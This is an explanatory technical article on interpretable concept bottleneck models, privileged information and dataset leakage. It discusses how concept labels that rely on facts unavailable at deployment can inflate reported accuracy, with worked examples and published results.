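# Interpretable models that depend on facts unavailable when they are deployed

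## Concept labels and facts that are missing at deployment

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose users can follow how it gets from its input to its answer. Most neural networks that grade x-rays or identify birds are not interpretable, because their users can't make sense of the numbers computed between the image and the answer. One remedy is to explain the network afterwards without changing it (*post-hoc* explanation). Another is to restrict the network from the start so that people can read the steps it computes. Models built this way are *interpretable by design*, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names the concept bottleneck model as a promising example.

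A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts human concepts, such as "bone spur" or "curved beak", and then derives its answer from those predictions alone. It learns the concepts from examples that people have labeled. The labelers may have known facts that the model will not receive when it is deployed, such as a laboratory result, the contents of a second image, or the patient's condition a year later. Researchers disagree about whether such labels are a sound way to train the model or a source of accuracy figures that the deployed model cannot match. Distinguishing between the different accuracies that people report for the same model resolves some of this disagreement.

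### What "interpretable by design" asks for

The best-known argument for building readable models is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in its domain. She objects to post-hoc explanations because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original redundant, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. For example, if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong.

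*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account, with three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a human user with limited time. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The values of the concepts must determine the output, so that changing the background of a photograph, for example, doesn't change the output if the concepts stay the same. The rule that combines the concepts must be small enough to reason with, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if each condition is clear.

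The first requirement assumes that the user and the model work from the same representation of the object, because Barbiero and colleagues define the user's concept as a score that the user assigns to that representation. This assumption is harmless for "round" or "striped", since the person judges the same picture that the model receives. It fails for a concept whose value came from a laboratory test, because no function of the picture is certain to return that value. A model that uses such a concept can have a readable architecture even though nobody could determine the concept's value from the model's input.

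### The bottleneck and three ways to train it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the architecture its current form, though they trace the idea to face and animal recognition systems from 2009. The training data are triples $(x, c, y)$: an input, a list of $k$ concept labels, and the correct answer. The model is the composition

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Here $g$, the *concept encoder*, maps the input to $k$ concept scores, and $f$, the *label predictor*, maps those scores to the answer. (The names come from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.) To turn an ordinary network into a CBM, one resizes a layer to $k$ units and penalizes any difference between a unit's output and its concept label. A radiologist can then read the score for "bone spur", overwrite it, and see whether the predicted severity changes.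 Overwriting a predicted concept score is called an *intervention*.

*Task accuracy* is how well $f(g(x))$ predicts $y$. *Concept accuracy* is how well $g(x)$ predicts $c$, averaged over the concepts. *True-concept accuracy* is how well $f$ would predict $y$ if it received the recorded labels $c$, and it is easy to mistake for task accuracy. A hospital cares about *deployment-condition accuracy*, the accuracy of the model when it receives only what it will receive in use.

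Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. What separates them is the material on which $f$ learns.

- **Independent training** fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns to predict $c$ from $x$, and the label predictor learns to predict $y$ from the *true* labels $c$. In use, $f$ nonetheless receives the encoder's predictions, which it never met in training.
- **Sequential training** fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains $f$ on the *predicted* concepts $g(x)$. The label predictor can therefore adapt to whatever mistakes the encoder makes.
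- **Joint training** also feeds $f$ the *predicted* concepts but fits both parts at once, minimizing the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. A small $\lambda$ lets the encoder bend the concepts toward whatever helps the answer. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the concept labels stop mattering, and as it grows without limit the scheme approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues ran all three on knee x-rays and bird photographs, alongside a *no-concept baseline*, a network trained on the same inputs and answers but not on concept labels.

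| Training scheme | What $f$ learns from | Knee x-rays: error in grade (RMSE, scale 0–3) | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | predicted concepts | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No-concept baseline | no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced performance only on the bird task, where joint training recovered most of the loss, and not on the knee task. These figures are fair in one respect, because every model received only an image at test time. For the birds, the sequential and joint versions pass raw real-valued scores to $f$ instead of a yes or no for each concept, and a raw score can carry information that the label does not.

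The approach has expanded beyond classifiers with a hundred concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its use in image generators and protein models, and applies a version with over a hundred thousand concepts to language. Where the labels come from has become a bigger question as the approach has grown, but most of the careful measurements were made on the two older datasets.

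### Knees and birds

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) is a long-running American study of knee disease. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and imaged their knees over repeated visits, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview page from NIAMS, the US government's arthritis research institute. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from the study, each of one knee at one visit. Their models predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard score for severity, with the two lowest of its five levels merged. The 10 concepts are ordinal grades for bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. These labels are *instance-level*, meaning radiologists graded each knee separately, so two knees with the same severity can have different concept labels.

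*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes the bird dataset, known as CUB. Wah and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid crowd workers to mark 312 yes-or-no attributes on each, nearly all of them the color, pattern or shape of a body part. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 binary concepts and used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same labels (*class-level* labels). *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) calls CUB the standard visual benchmark for CBMs. CUB also has a flaw unrelated to its concepts. Caltech warns on the download page that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, the image collection on which most vision networks start their training. Koh and colleagues' bird encoder was also pretrained on ImageNet, so its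 training data may have included some of the test images.

### Three routes for a missing fact

*Privileged information* is the usual name for facts that are available during training but not at deployment. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting, before an operation, how a patient will be doing three weeks after it. The records of past patients include complications during the operation and symptoms in the two weeks after it. These facts aren't available before a new patient's operation, but they are stored in the same database as the facts that are. The problems they can cause depend on where in the pipeline they are used.

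Complications recorded after an operation might become inputs to the model. If a developer feeds in every column of the database, the resulting model requires the complications to predict the outcome. It will perform very well on historical records, where those columns are full, but before an actual operation it will either fail to run or run on filler values. This is the simplest form of *dataset leakage*, and an engineer can catch it by checking when each input becomes available.

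Facts that are missing at deployment might instead *shape the training labels*. Suppose the model takes only pre-operative data, so all its inputs are available at deployment, but one of its concepts is "fragile patient", and the person who assigned that label had read the whole file, including any complications. The encoder must then use the early data to predict a judgment that relied on later data. The model still runs, but the encoder gets the concept wrong in cases where the later data decided it, or it picks up some other feature of the early data that happens to correlate with the label.

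Every concept label in a CBM is privileged information, because the deployed model never receives it. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) had already treated image attributes this way in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, which used attributes, bounding boxes and image tags only during training to help classify objects. Since all concept labels are missing at deployment, the important difference between them is whether the input contains the fact behind the label. Another of Vapnik and Izmailov's examples is a pathologist's written report on a biopsy image. The report describes the pixels the model will receive, so a good enough encoder could in principle recover most of it, but pre-operative data, however detailed, do not contain a complication that occurs during surgery.

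Concept labels in real datasets can include facts that are missing at deployment, though few datasets document this as clearly as OAI. Some OAI concepts have fractional grades such as 1.2 or 1.4, which record how a knee changed between visits and, as Koh and colleagues put it, "cannot be deduced by looking at a single timepoint". They cut off the fractions before training.

Finally, someone might *supply the fact during testing*. Koh and colleagues simulate a radiologist correcting the model by having a program replace the predicted value of a concept with the recorded one. If the program does this for every concept, the result is true-concept accuracy. This is a fair estimate of performance in use if someone will be there who can supply those values from the information available. It is not a fair estimate if the values came from a test that will not have been run when the model is used.

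A model can depend on missing facts in more than one of these ways, and reading its architecture will show only the unavailable input. Recorded labels that were based on missing facts, and tests that supply those labels, look no different from any others.

### A biopsy marker, worked through

An invented example shows how large the gap can get. A hospital wants to diagnose a disease $y$ from an image $x$. Half of the patients have the disease. Past patients also had a biopsy, which shows whether a marker $c$ is present, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. New patients will have no biopsy. The developers build a CBM with the marker as its only concept, and the encoder identifies the marker correctly from the image in 80% of cases. Whether the encoder misreads the marker is independent of whether the marker is misleading about the disease. The image contains no other sign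 of the disease.

The best label predictor just follows the marker. Give it the recorded biopsy results and it is right 95% of the time, which is the true-concept accuracy. In use it gets the encoder's reading, and then there are two ways to be right. Either the reading is correct and the marker agrees with the disease, or the reading is wrong and the marker is wrong too, so that the errors cancel:

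$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77.$$

Accuracy under deployment conditions is 77%. With enough data, a no-concept baseline that learns to diagnose directly from the image also reaches 77%, because the image's only information about the disease is an imperfect trace of the marker. The 18 points between 77% and 95% depend on the biopsy, so none of the training schemes can recover them.

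The two models, one trained independently and the other sequentially, make identical diagnoses but differ in their stated confidence. Under independent training, $f$ learns from real biopsies that a positive marker means disease with probability 95%. When it is given the encoder's yes or no instead, it still reports 95% but is right only 77% of the time, so it is badly overconfident. Under sequential training, $f$ learns from the encoder's readings, which match the diagnosis 77% of the time, and it reports 77%.

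True-concept accuracy is also a poor guide to what is worth improving. A perfect biopsy would raise true-concept accuracy by five points, to 100%, and accuracy in use by three, to 80%. Improving the encoder's reading of the marker from 80% to 90% instead would raise accuracy in use by nine points, to 86%, without changing true-concept accuracy.

The results depend on these assumptions. If the two kinds of error were not independent, accuracy in use could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on how often they cancel. If the image showed a further sign of the disease that the marker misses, the no-concept baseline could use it and outperform the CBM, whose only concept does not capture it. This defect, called *concept incompleteness*, is separate from the missing biopsy, but the two are easy to confuse because both lead to disappointing accuracy.

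### Why labels cannot add what the input lacks

The general reason for the 77% is a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Write $I(X;Y)$ for the *mutual information* between input and answer, which measures how much observing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For any encoder $g$,

$$I(g(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y).$$

Processing an input can preserve or destroy information about the answer, but it cannot create it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that for problems with two classes, the best possible classifier for the processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the raw data.

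This applies even to an encoder that learned from biopsies, which contained information beyond the images. Those biopsies came from other patients, and they influenced which function $g$ training produced. Once training ends, $g$ is fixed and takes only an image as input, so any information in its output about a new patient must come from that patient's image.

In the biopsy example, the diagnosis has one bit of uncertainty. The recorded marker removes 0.71 bits of it, and the image removes 0.22. The inequality doesn't limit how much the recorded marker can remove, because the marker is not a function of the image. This is why true-concept accuracy can exceed anything the deployed model could achieve.

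The usual formal conditions on good concepts do not flag this problem. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) want concepts that lose nothing the task needs, $I(Y;C) \approx I(Y;X)$, because they worry that $C$ might carry too little information. The marker violates this condition by carrying too much. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete when the input adds no information about the answer beyond the concepts, $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, and the marker passes that test perfectly. The problem shows up in $I(Y;C \mid X)$, the information the recorded concept adds about the answer beyond the input. It is 0.49 bits here and would be zero for a concept that anyone could read off the image.

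Concept labels can still help, because the inequality is about the best possible classifier, which nobody ever has. Turgeman and Tirer's main result concerns the gap between that classifier and a trained one. They take two overlapping clouds of points in many dimensions and a classifier that assigns each new point to the nearer estimated center. Then they compress the data to fewer dimensions without changing the distance between the centers. When the two classes have the same number of training examples, compression lowers their estimate of the error rate for every finite number of examples, although it adds no information. It removes directions in which the data vary but the centers don't differ, so the classifier has less to estimate. The advantage vanishes with unlimited data.

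Concept labels plausibly work in a similar way, by pointing the encoder toward the few features of a large image that matter. Koh and colleagues analyze a linear version of the problem and find that independent training helps most when the concepts are few compared with the dimensions of the input and when their labels are less noisy than the answers. Their x-ray results fit this analysis, since the CBMs beat the no-concept baseline and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the data. These results are consistent with the inequality and suggest that 21,340 training observations were too few for the baseline to find everything the x-rays contain. In the biopsy example, a CBM might likewise reach 77% with fewer images than the baseline needs, but it would not exceed 77%.

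### The positions

Vapnik and Izmailov hold that facts available only in training (*privileged information*) help a machine as a teacher's explanations help a student, letting it learn a good rule from far fewer examples. Critics concerned with dataset leakage object that accuracy measured using facts missing at deployment is a poor guide to how the model will perform in use. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, doubt that there is a benefit, because they found that current methods fail to transfer knowledge from privileged information and that the reported gains may have other causes. Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, are among those who treat any information in a concept score beyond its label (*concept leakage*) as a defect that undermines the explanation.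 Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and that a model then needs some concept leakage to be accurate enough to use. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but hold that accuracy figures are not enough to tell whether it is, and that this requires testing whether a concept score depends on the part of the image a person would check.

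## The case for training on facts the deployed model will not have

People usually need far fewer examples than a machine to learn the same distinction, and one likely reason is that people have teachers. A pathologist teaching a medical student to read biopsy slides labels each one "cancer" or "not cancer", but also points out the cells that matter, compares the slide with others and admits when a case is unclear. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) proposed giving machines the same kind of help.

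Ordinary supervised learning trains on pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct answer. Learning using privileged information (LUPI) trains on triplets $(x_i, x_i^*, y_i)$, where $x_i^*$ is extra information the teacher provides about example $i$. The goal in both is a rule $f(x)$ that makes as few errors as possible on new cases, which come without $x^*$. According to *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026), privileged information changes how training arrives at the rule but not what the rule may use after deployment.

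Records of what happened later can serve as the "teacher" in place of a person. Vapnik and Izmailov give the example of predicting exchange rates, where the historical data include the rates that followed each moment of prediction. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a summary of the 2009 work, gives a medical example in which a model predicts a treatment's outcome after a year from the patient's current symptoms, with the symptoms at three, six and nine months used as $x^*$. On this view, a developer who deletes such columns from a hospital's records because they will be empty when the model is deployed discards information that could help train it.

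### Slack, and why knowing it would speed up learning

The original argument concerns the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and keeps that boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side. Write the labels as $y_i = \pm 1$ and the boundary as $w \cdot x + b = 0$. If some flat boundary separates the training data perfectly, the SVM looks for the smallest $w$ that satisfies $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1$ for every example. Real classes usually overlap, so the SVM allows each example a *slack* $\xi_i \geq 0$, the amount by which it may miss that requirement, and charges for the total:

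$$\min_{w,b,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1 - \xi_i.$$

An example with a slack above 1 lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

Learning is much slower when classes overlap. Statistical learning theory bounds how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the $n$ training examples. This bound shrinks like $1/n$ when the classes are separable, but only like $1/\sqrt{n}$ when they are not. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that 320 examples at the fast rate give a bound of the same order as 100,000 at the slow one. They suspect the difference comes from the number of unknowns. A separable problem in $d$ dimensions has about $d$ unknowns, while an overlapping one has about $d + n$ because each training example adds an unknown slack.

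Suppose an oracle supplied the slack each example would have under the best possible rule. The learner would know which examples violate the margin and by how much, and would only have to find the boundary. Vapnik and Izmailov cite a proof from the 2009 work that this "Oracle SVM" recovers the $1/n$ rate.

No real teacher knows the slacks, but a teacher may know things that help to estimate them. A pathologist who notes "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin" is probably describing a hard example. The algorithm *SVM+* uses such hints by replacing the $n$ separate slacks with one simple function of the privileged features, $\xi_i = w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*$. In the linear form that Sharmanska and colleagues give, it solves

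$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|w\|^2 + \gamma\|w^*\|^2\right) + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*\right)$$

subject to

$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1 - (w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*), \qquad w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^* \geq 0.$$

Training fits the boundary and the slack function together, but the deployed classifier keeps only $w$ and $b$, so it needs only $x$ as input. Sharmanska and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hard example, whose estimated slack is 10, and an easy one, whose estimated slack is 0. The hard example's constraint becomes $y_1(w \cdot x_1 + b) \geq -9$, which almost any boundary meets. The easy example's constraint still requires a value of at least 1, so that example largely determines where the boundary goes.

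This alone doesn't achieve the $1/n$ rate, because training must also learn the slack function. Vapnik and Izmailov say that this part normally converges at the rate $\sqrt{h^*/n}$, where $h^*$ measures how flexible the slack functions are. With an ordinary teacher, the rate therefore stays slow but has a smaller constant, which can still help a lot. A faster rate requires well-chosen privileged features. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions under which a related method learns much faster. Vapnik and Izmailov regard choosing such features as the skill that distinguishes good teachers from poor ones.

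Unhelpful privileged features should do little harm. Gavrilov's summary shows that the possible solutions of SVM+ include those of the ordinary SVM. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, a flexible enough slack function can take any values, and the privileged features stop mattering. A developer can choose $\gamma$ by testing on held-out data, though SVM+ has more settings to tune.

The most impressive early results come from proteins. Vapnik's *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* describes classifiers that tell two protein families apart from their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as privileged information. Determining a structure was slow and difficult, so a classifier that needed only the sequence was valuable. SVM+ had a lower error rate than the SVM in 66 of 77 cases, and in nine of them the error fell at least fivefold. For one pair of families, it fell from 43.3%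 to 6.7%. For another, it stayed at 36.2%, even though a classifier that received the structures made no errors. The successes are believable because a protein's sequence largely determines its structure, so the information the structures added was mostly in the sequence already, in a form that is hard to learn from a small sample.

### Two conditions for transfer

The pair stuck at 36.2% shows that a very accurate privileged rule isn't enough. Vapnik and Izmailov later proposed a more direct mechanism, *knowledge transfer*, and Provodin and colleagues draw two conditions from it. The rule that uses privileged information must be more accurate than the best rule learned from $x$ alone, and it must be possible to transfer that rule into a better rule on $x$. A developer can check the first condition in an afternoon, but it is much harder to know in advance whether the second will hold.

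According to Vapnik and Izmailov, a rule on the pathologist's report would be more accurate than a rule on the image, even though the report only describes the image, because the report uses a specialized language. Pixels can depict faces and buildings as well as tissue, so a rule on pixels has to be chosen from an enormous set of candidates. The pathologist's vocabulary covers little besides the growth of cancer, so it allows far fewer candidates, and a small sample is enough to pick a good one. This makes the report easier to learn from, but they add in a footnote that a rule on $x^*$ cannot beat the best possible rule on $x$, "since all information originates in space X".

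That footnote fits the pathologist example but not their own surgery example, where a rule that uses the complications can beat every rule that doesn't. A model could still learn from the surgical records which early signs tend to precede complications, but it can't learn everything the records contain.

Knowledge transfer has three steps:

1. Learn a rule on $x^*$ and break it into a small number of components.
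2. For each component, train a regression that predicts its value from $x$.
3. Combine the predicted components into a classifier, and refit the weights if the predictions are rough.

In the simplest version, the components are the privileged features themselves. The system predicts these human-supplied features from the input, then predicts the answer from the predicted features, which makes it very nearly a CBM. The regressions correspond to the concept encoder $g$ and the combining rule to the label predictor $f$. Vapnik and Izmailov published this five years before Koh and colleagues' paper, but their aim was to learn from fewer examples, not to make the model readable.

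Vapnik and Izmailov tested the idea on aerial pictures, some of which contained a target. A wide-view, low-resolution camera supplied the 15 ordinary features. A high-resolution camera, which covered too little ground to use in operation, supplied 116 privileged ones. They predicted all 116 from the 15 and gave an SVM both sets. With 192 training examples, the largest number they tried, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error between an SVM trained on the low-resolution features and one trained on the high-resolution features.

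This is a striking result for facts that a blurry picture only partly contains. It is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the 116 predictions are functions of the 15 features, so they added no information about a new picture. They helped this kind of classifier make better use of the features. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. Its privileged facts are summary statistics, such as averages, of data that the model already receives. They add no information, but they can lower the best error that a fixed architecture can reach. The theorem depends on "useful teachers", whose corrections are closer to ideal than the learner's own, and on the learner being able to reproduce the teacher's predictions from ordinary inputs.

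### Soft labels from a better-informed teacher

Predicting the privileged facts can be harder than the task itself. Writing a pathologist's report from a slide, for example, is probably harder than sorting the slide into cancerous or healthy. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, therefore transfer only the teacher's opinion of the answer. They build on *distillation*, a technique for training a small model to imitate a large one, and call their version *generalized distillation*:

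1. Train a teacher model $f_t$ to predict $y$ from the privileged features. In the original version it receives $x^*$ alone. In the version that Provodin and colleagues describe, it receives both $x$ and $x^*$.
2. Compute a *soft label* for each training example, $s_i = \sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$. The function $\sigma$ (the softmax) turns the teacher's scores into probabilities, and the *temperature* $T$ controls how cautious these are.
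3. Train a student model on $x$ alone to match both the true labels and the soft ones:

$$f_s = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. If the teacher scores "cancer" at 4 and "healthy" at 0, a temperature of 1 gives a soft label of 98% cancer, and a temperature of 4 gives 73%.

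Soft labels serve a similar purpose to the slacks. A true label marks a slide as cancerous, while a soft label of 60% also shows that it is a close call, so the student doesn't distort its rule to get that slide right. According to Lopez-Paz and colleagues' analysis, a teacher helps when its rule is simple and accurate and its soft labels let the student learn at a rate faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. They believe soft labels generally allow this faster rate because a soft label contains more information than a hard one, but they don't prove it. Provodin and colleagues consider the faster rate a strong requirement that is hard to meet in general.

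Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four simulations that show where the method works. In each, they trained the student on 200 examples with 50 features and measured accuracy on 10,000 new examples.

| What the teacher receives | Teacher, with $x^*$ at test | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that matter, the same three for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
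| Noise-free versions of the student's features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Three features that matter, a different three for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The teacher closes nearly the whole gap when it can convey to the student something that holds for every example, such as which three features to use. People hope concept labels will do roughly the same for a large image. The noise-free features are more like a laboratory result that can only be partly inferred from an image. They give the teacher the information that noise hid in each training example, but a new example has new noise. In this simulation, the noise limits any classifier on the student's features to 75% accuracy, regardless of how it is trained, so the student could not have closed most of the gap to the teacher's 90%. Lopez-Paz and colleagues found that the two-point gain in this simulation was not statistically significant.

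They also trained on blurred images of handwritten digits, using the sharp originals as privileged information, and found that the benefit shrank with more data. They expected this because the method is meant for small samples. Researchers dispute whether such gains hold outside small samples and simulations, and Provodin and colleagues report several failures to reproduce them.

### Attributes as privileged information

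Sharmanska and colleagues applied LUPI to image attributes, the kind of label that a CBM uses as concepts. They used ten animals from the Animals with Attributes dataset, which describes each animal by 85 properties such as color, texture, body parts and behavior. Each of their 45 tasks was to tell two animals apart after training on 100 images of each. The final classifier received only image features.

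Besides SVM+, they tried their own method, *Margin Transfer*. It trains an SVM on the attributes and records how far each training example falls on the correct side of the boundary. It then trains a second SVM on the images, requiring a wide margin for examples that were easy to classify by their attributes and almost none for the hard ones. Margin Transfer beat the plain SVM in 32 of the 45 tasks, and SVM+ did so in 27. The gains were small. One of the larger ones was in distinguishing hippopotamuses from rats, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.7%, while a classifier that received the attributes at test time reached 88.4%.

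This experiment supports concept labels less strongly than it appears to. Another model predicted the attribute values, as probabilities, from images, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels that draw on outside facts. The attributes also have a different role than in a CBM. They change how much each training example counts but are not part of the trained classifier, so it has no concepts for anyone to read.

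In a companion experiment, privileged information helped even when the privileged rule was less accurate than the ordinary one. The privileged information was a box drawn around the object. For rugby balls, SVM+ raised accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%, although a classifier that used only the contents of the box reached 71.1%. SVM+ can benefit from features that are poor at the task because it uses them only to estimate how hard each example is. Margin Transfer, which relies on the accuracy of the privileged classifier, did not improve accuracy on the same task.

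### Concept labels on knee x-rays

A CBM keeps its concepts after training, but Koh and colleagues stress that nobody needs to annotate them at test time. Their knee x-rays are a favorable case for teaching of this sort, since radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the severity grade. (Where those labels came from raises problems of its own.)

The sequential and joint models had about 5% less error there than the no-concept baseline (0.418 against 0.441). Error varied between training runs by about 0.004 for those two models and 0.006 for the baseline (two standard deviations), so chance differences between runs don't explain the gap. They could explain the independent model's smaller advantage, since its error varied by 0.024. All runs used the same split of patients into training and test groups, so these ranges don't measure how much the result would change with other patients.

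The saving in data was larger, since the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the baseline. Koh and colleagues argue that this lets developers have doctors grade each x-ray instead of collecting more x-rays. A new training example may require an invasive or expensive procedure on a patient, while a doctor already reading an x-ray can add a few grades fairly cheaply. There was no comparable saving on the bird task.

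Koh and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the effect of the concept labels from that of the bottleneck. They trained a *multitask* network to predict the severity grade and, as a side task, to make its last layer predictive of the concepts, without forcing the grade prediction to pass through them. Its error was 0.425, about 70% of the way from the baseline to the best CBMs, and its range of 0.010 overlaps with theirs. So most of the benefit on the x-rays seems to come from learning the concepts, with little or none from forcing the answer through them.

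The bird results fit this reading even better. The multitask network misclassified 16.2% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the baseline, while every bottleneck model did worse than the baseline. Training on concept labels can apparently improve accuracy even where the bottleneck reduces it. However, the multitask network lacks what makes a CBM attractive, because changing one of its concept predictions does not change its answer.

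Concept labels may also make a model less reliant on an image's background, a benefit that has little to do with sample size. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The baseline got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the joint CBM got 48.2% wrong. A concept like "black wing" occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of it. Koh and colleagues don't expect just any set of concepts to protect a model in this way.

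### How much the labels can save

Koh and colleagues' analysis of a linear problem puts a number on the saving. The input $X$ has $d$ normally distributed components, the $k$ concepts $C$ are linear functions of the input plus noise, and the answer $Y$ is a linear function of the concepts plus more noise:

$$C = XB + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = Cb + \varepsilon_2.$$

The noise in each concept has variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the noise in the answer has variance $\sigma_Y^2$. An independently trained CBM fits one regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to answer. The baseline fits a single regression from input to answer. A model's *excess error* is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor from $X$. As the number of training examples grows,

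$$\frac{\text{excess error of the CBM}}{\text{excess error of the baseline}} \leq \frac{k\sigma_Y^2 + d\sigma_C^2}{d\,(\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2)}.$$

The formula comes from counting coefficients. The baseline estimates $d$ coefficients with both kinds of noise present, so with $n$ examples its excess error is about $d(\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2)/n$. In the CBM, the noise in the answer affects only the regression on the $k$ concepts, so the excess error falls to at most about $(k\sigma_Y^2 + d\sigma_C^2)/n$.

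Take 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$. The bound is then

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.1}{100 \times (1 + 0.1)} = \frac{20}{110} \approx 0.18,$$

so the CBM has at most 18% of the baseline's excess error. The effect on total error is more modest, because the best possible predictor already has an error of 1.1. If each input component has variance 1 and there are 1,000 training examples, the baseline's total error is about 1.22 and the CBM's about 1.12, a reduction of 8%. With 100,000 examples, both are within about 0.001 of 1.1.

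The result assumes that every relationship is linear, that the models have the correct form, and that the input affects the answer only through the concepts. If the concepts left something out, only the baseline could learn it. The derivation also assumes that each of the CBM's two regressions has its own dataset, as large as the baseline's single one, and that the number of examples approaches infinity. A neural network that reads x-rays meets none of these assumptions exactly. The bound explains how concept labels could help, but it doesn't reliably predict the gain on a real dataset.

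The noise $\varepsilon_1$ is the part of each concept that the input doesn't contain, and the answer depends on it, so it plays the same role as a laboratory result that the deployed model never receives. If $\sigma_C^2$ rises from 0.1 to 1, the bound rises from 0.18 to 0.55, and at 10 it reaches 0.92. Labels that depend mostly on missing facts may therefore barely reduce the amount of training data needed. In the original example, a label predictor that received the recorded concepts at test time could reach an error of 1, but neither deployable model can get below 1.1. The case for privileged information is that concept labels bring a model close to 1.1 with fewer examples, but this doesn't justify reporting an error of 1 for the deployed model.

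## The case that unavailable facts make reported accuracy misleading

The error of 1 in the linear example is a correct measurement of a predictor that nobody can deploy. Researchers have published hundreds of papers with a similar flaw, most of them about models that have nothing to do with concepts. The usual name for the cause is *dataset leakage*: the use, in training or testing, of information that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. (Most authors write just "leakage" or "data leakage". Concept leakage is a different phenomenon with a similar name.)

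### What makes a feature legitimate

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as legitimate. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts sickness from the number of work days a person has missed. The correlation is real, but the missed days can be counted only after the person has been sick.

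Rosset and colleagues turn this into a rule for predictions about the future. Suppose the model must predict at time $t(x)$ and the outcome $y$ becomes known only later. A feature is legitimate if its value in the training data is one that somebody could have observed at $t(x)$. Following this rule prevents leakage completely, but is hard when staff keep updating the database. In one project at IBM, Rosset and colleagues predicted which companies would buy IBM products, partly from the text of the companies' websites. They had only the current websites, and some mentioned the IBM product Websphere because the company had already bought it. They deleted the obvious words by hand, but subtler traces could have remained.

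Even a fact about the past can be unavailable to a deployed model. Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020), in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, point out that an event may happen today but reach the database a week, a month or a year later. A developer working with old data will have the event in the dataset, but the deployed model will have to make its prediction without it if the event hasn't been recorded yet.

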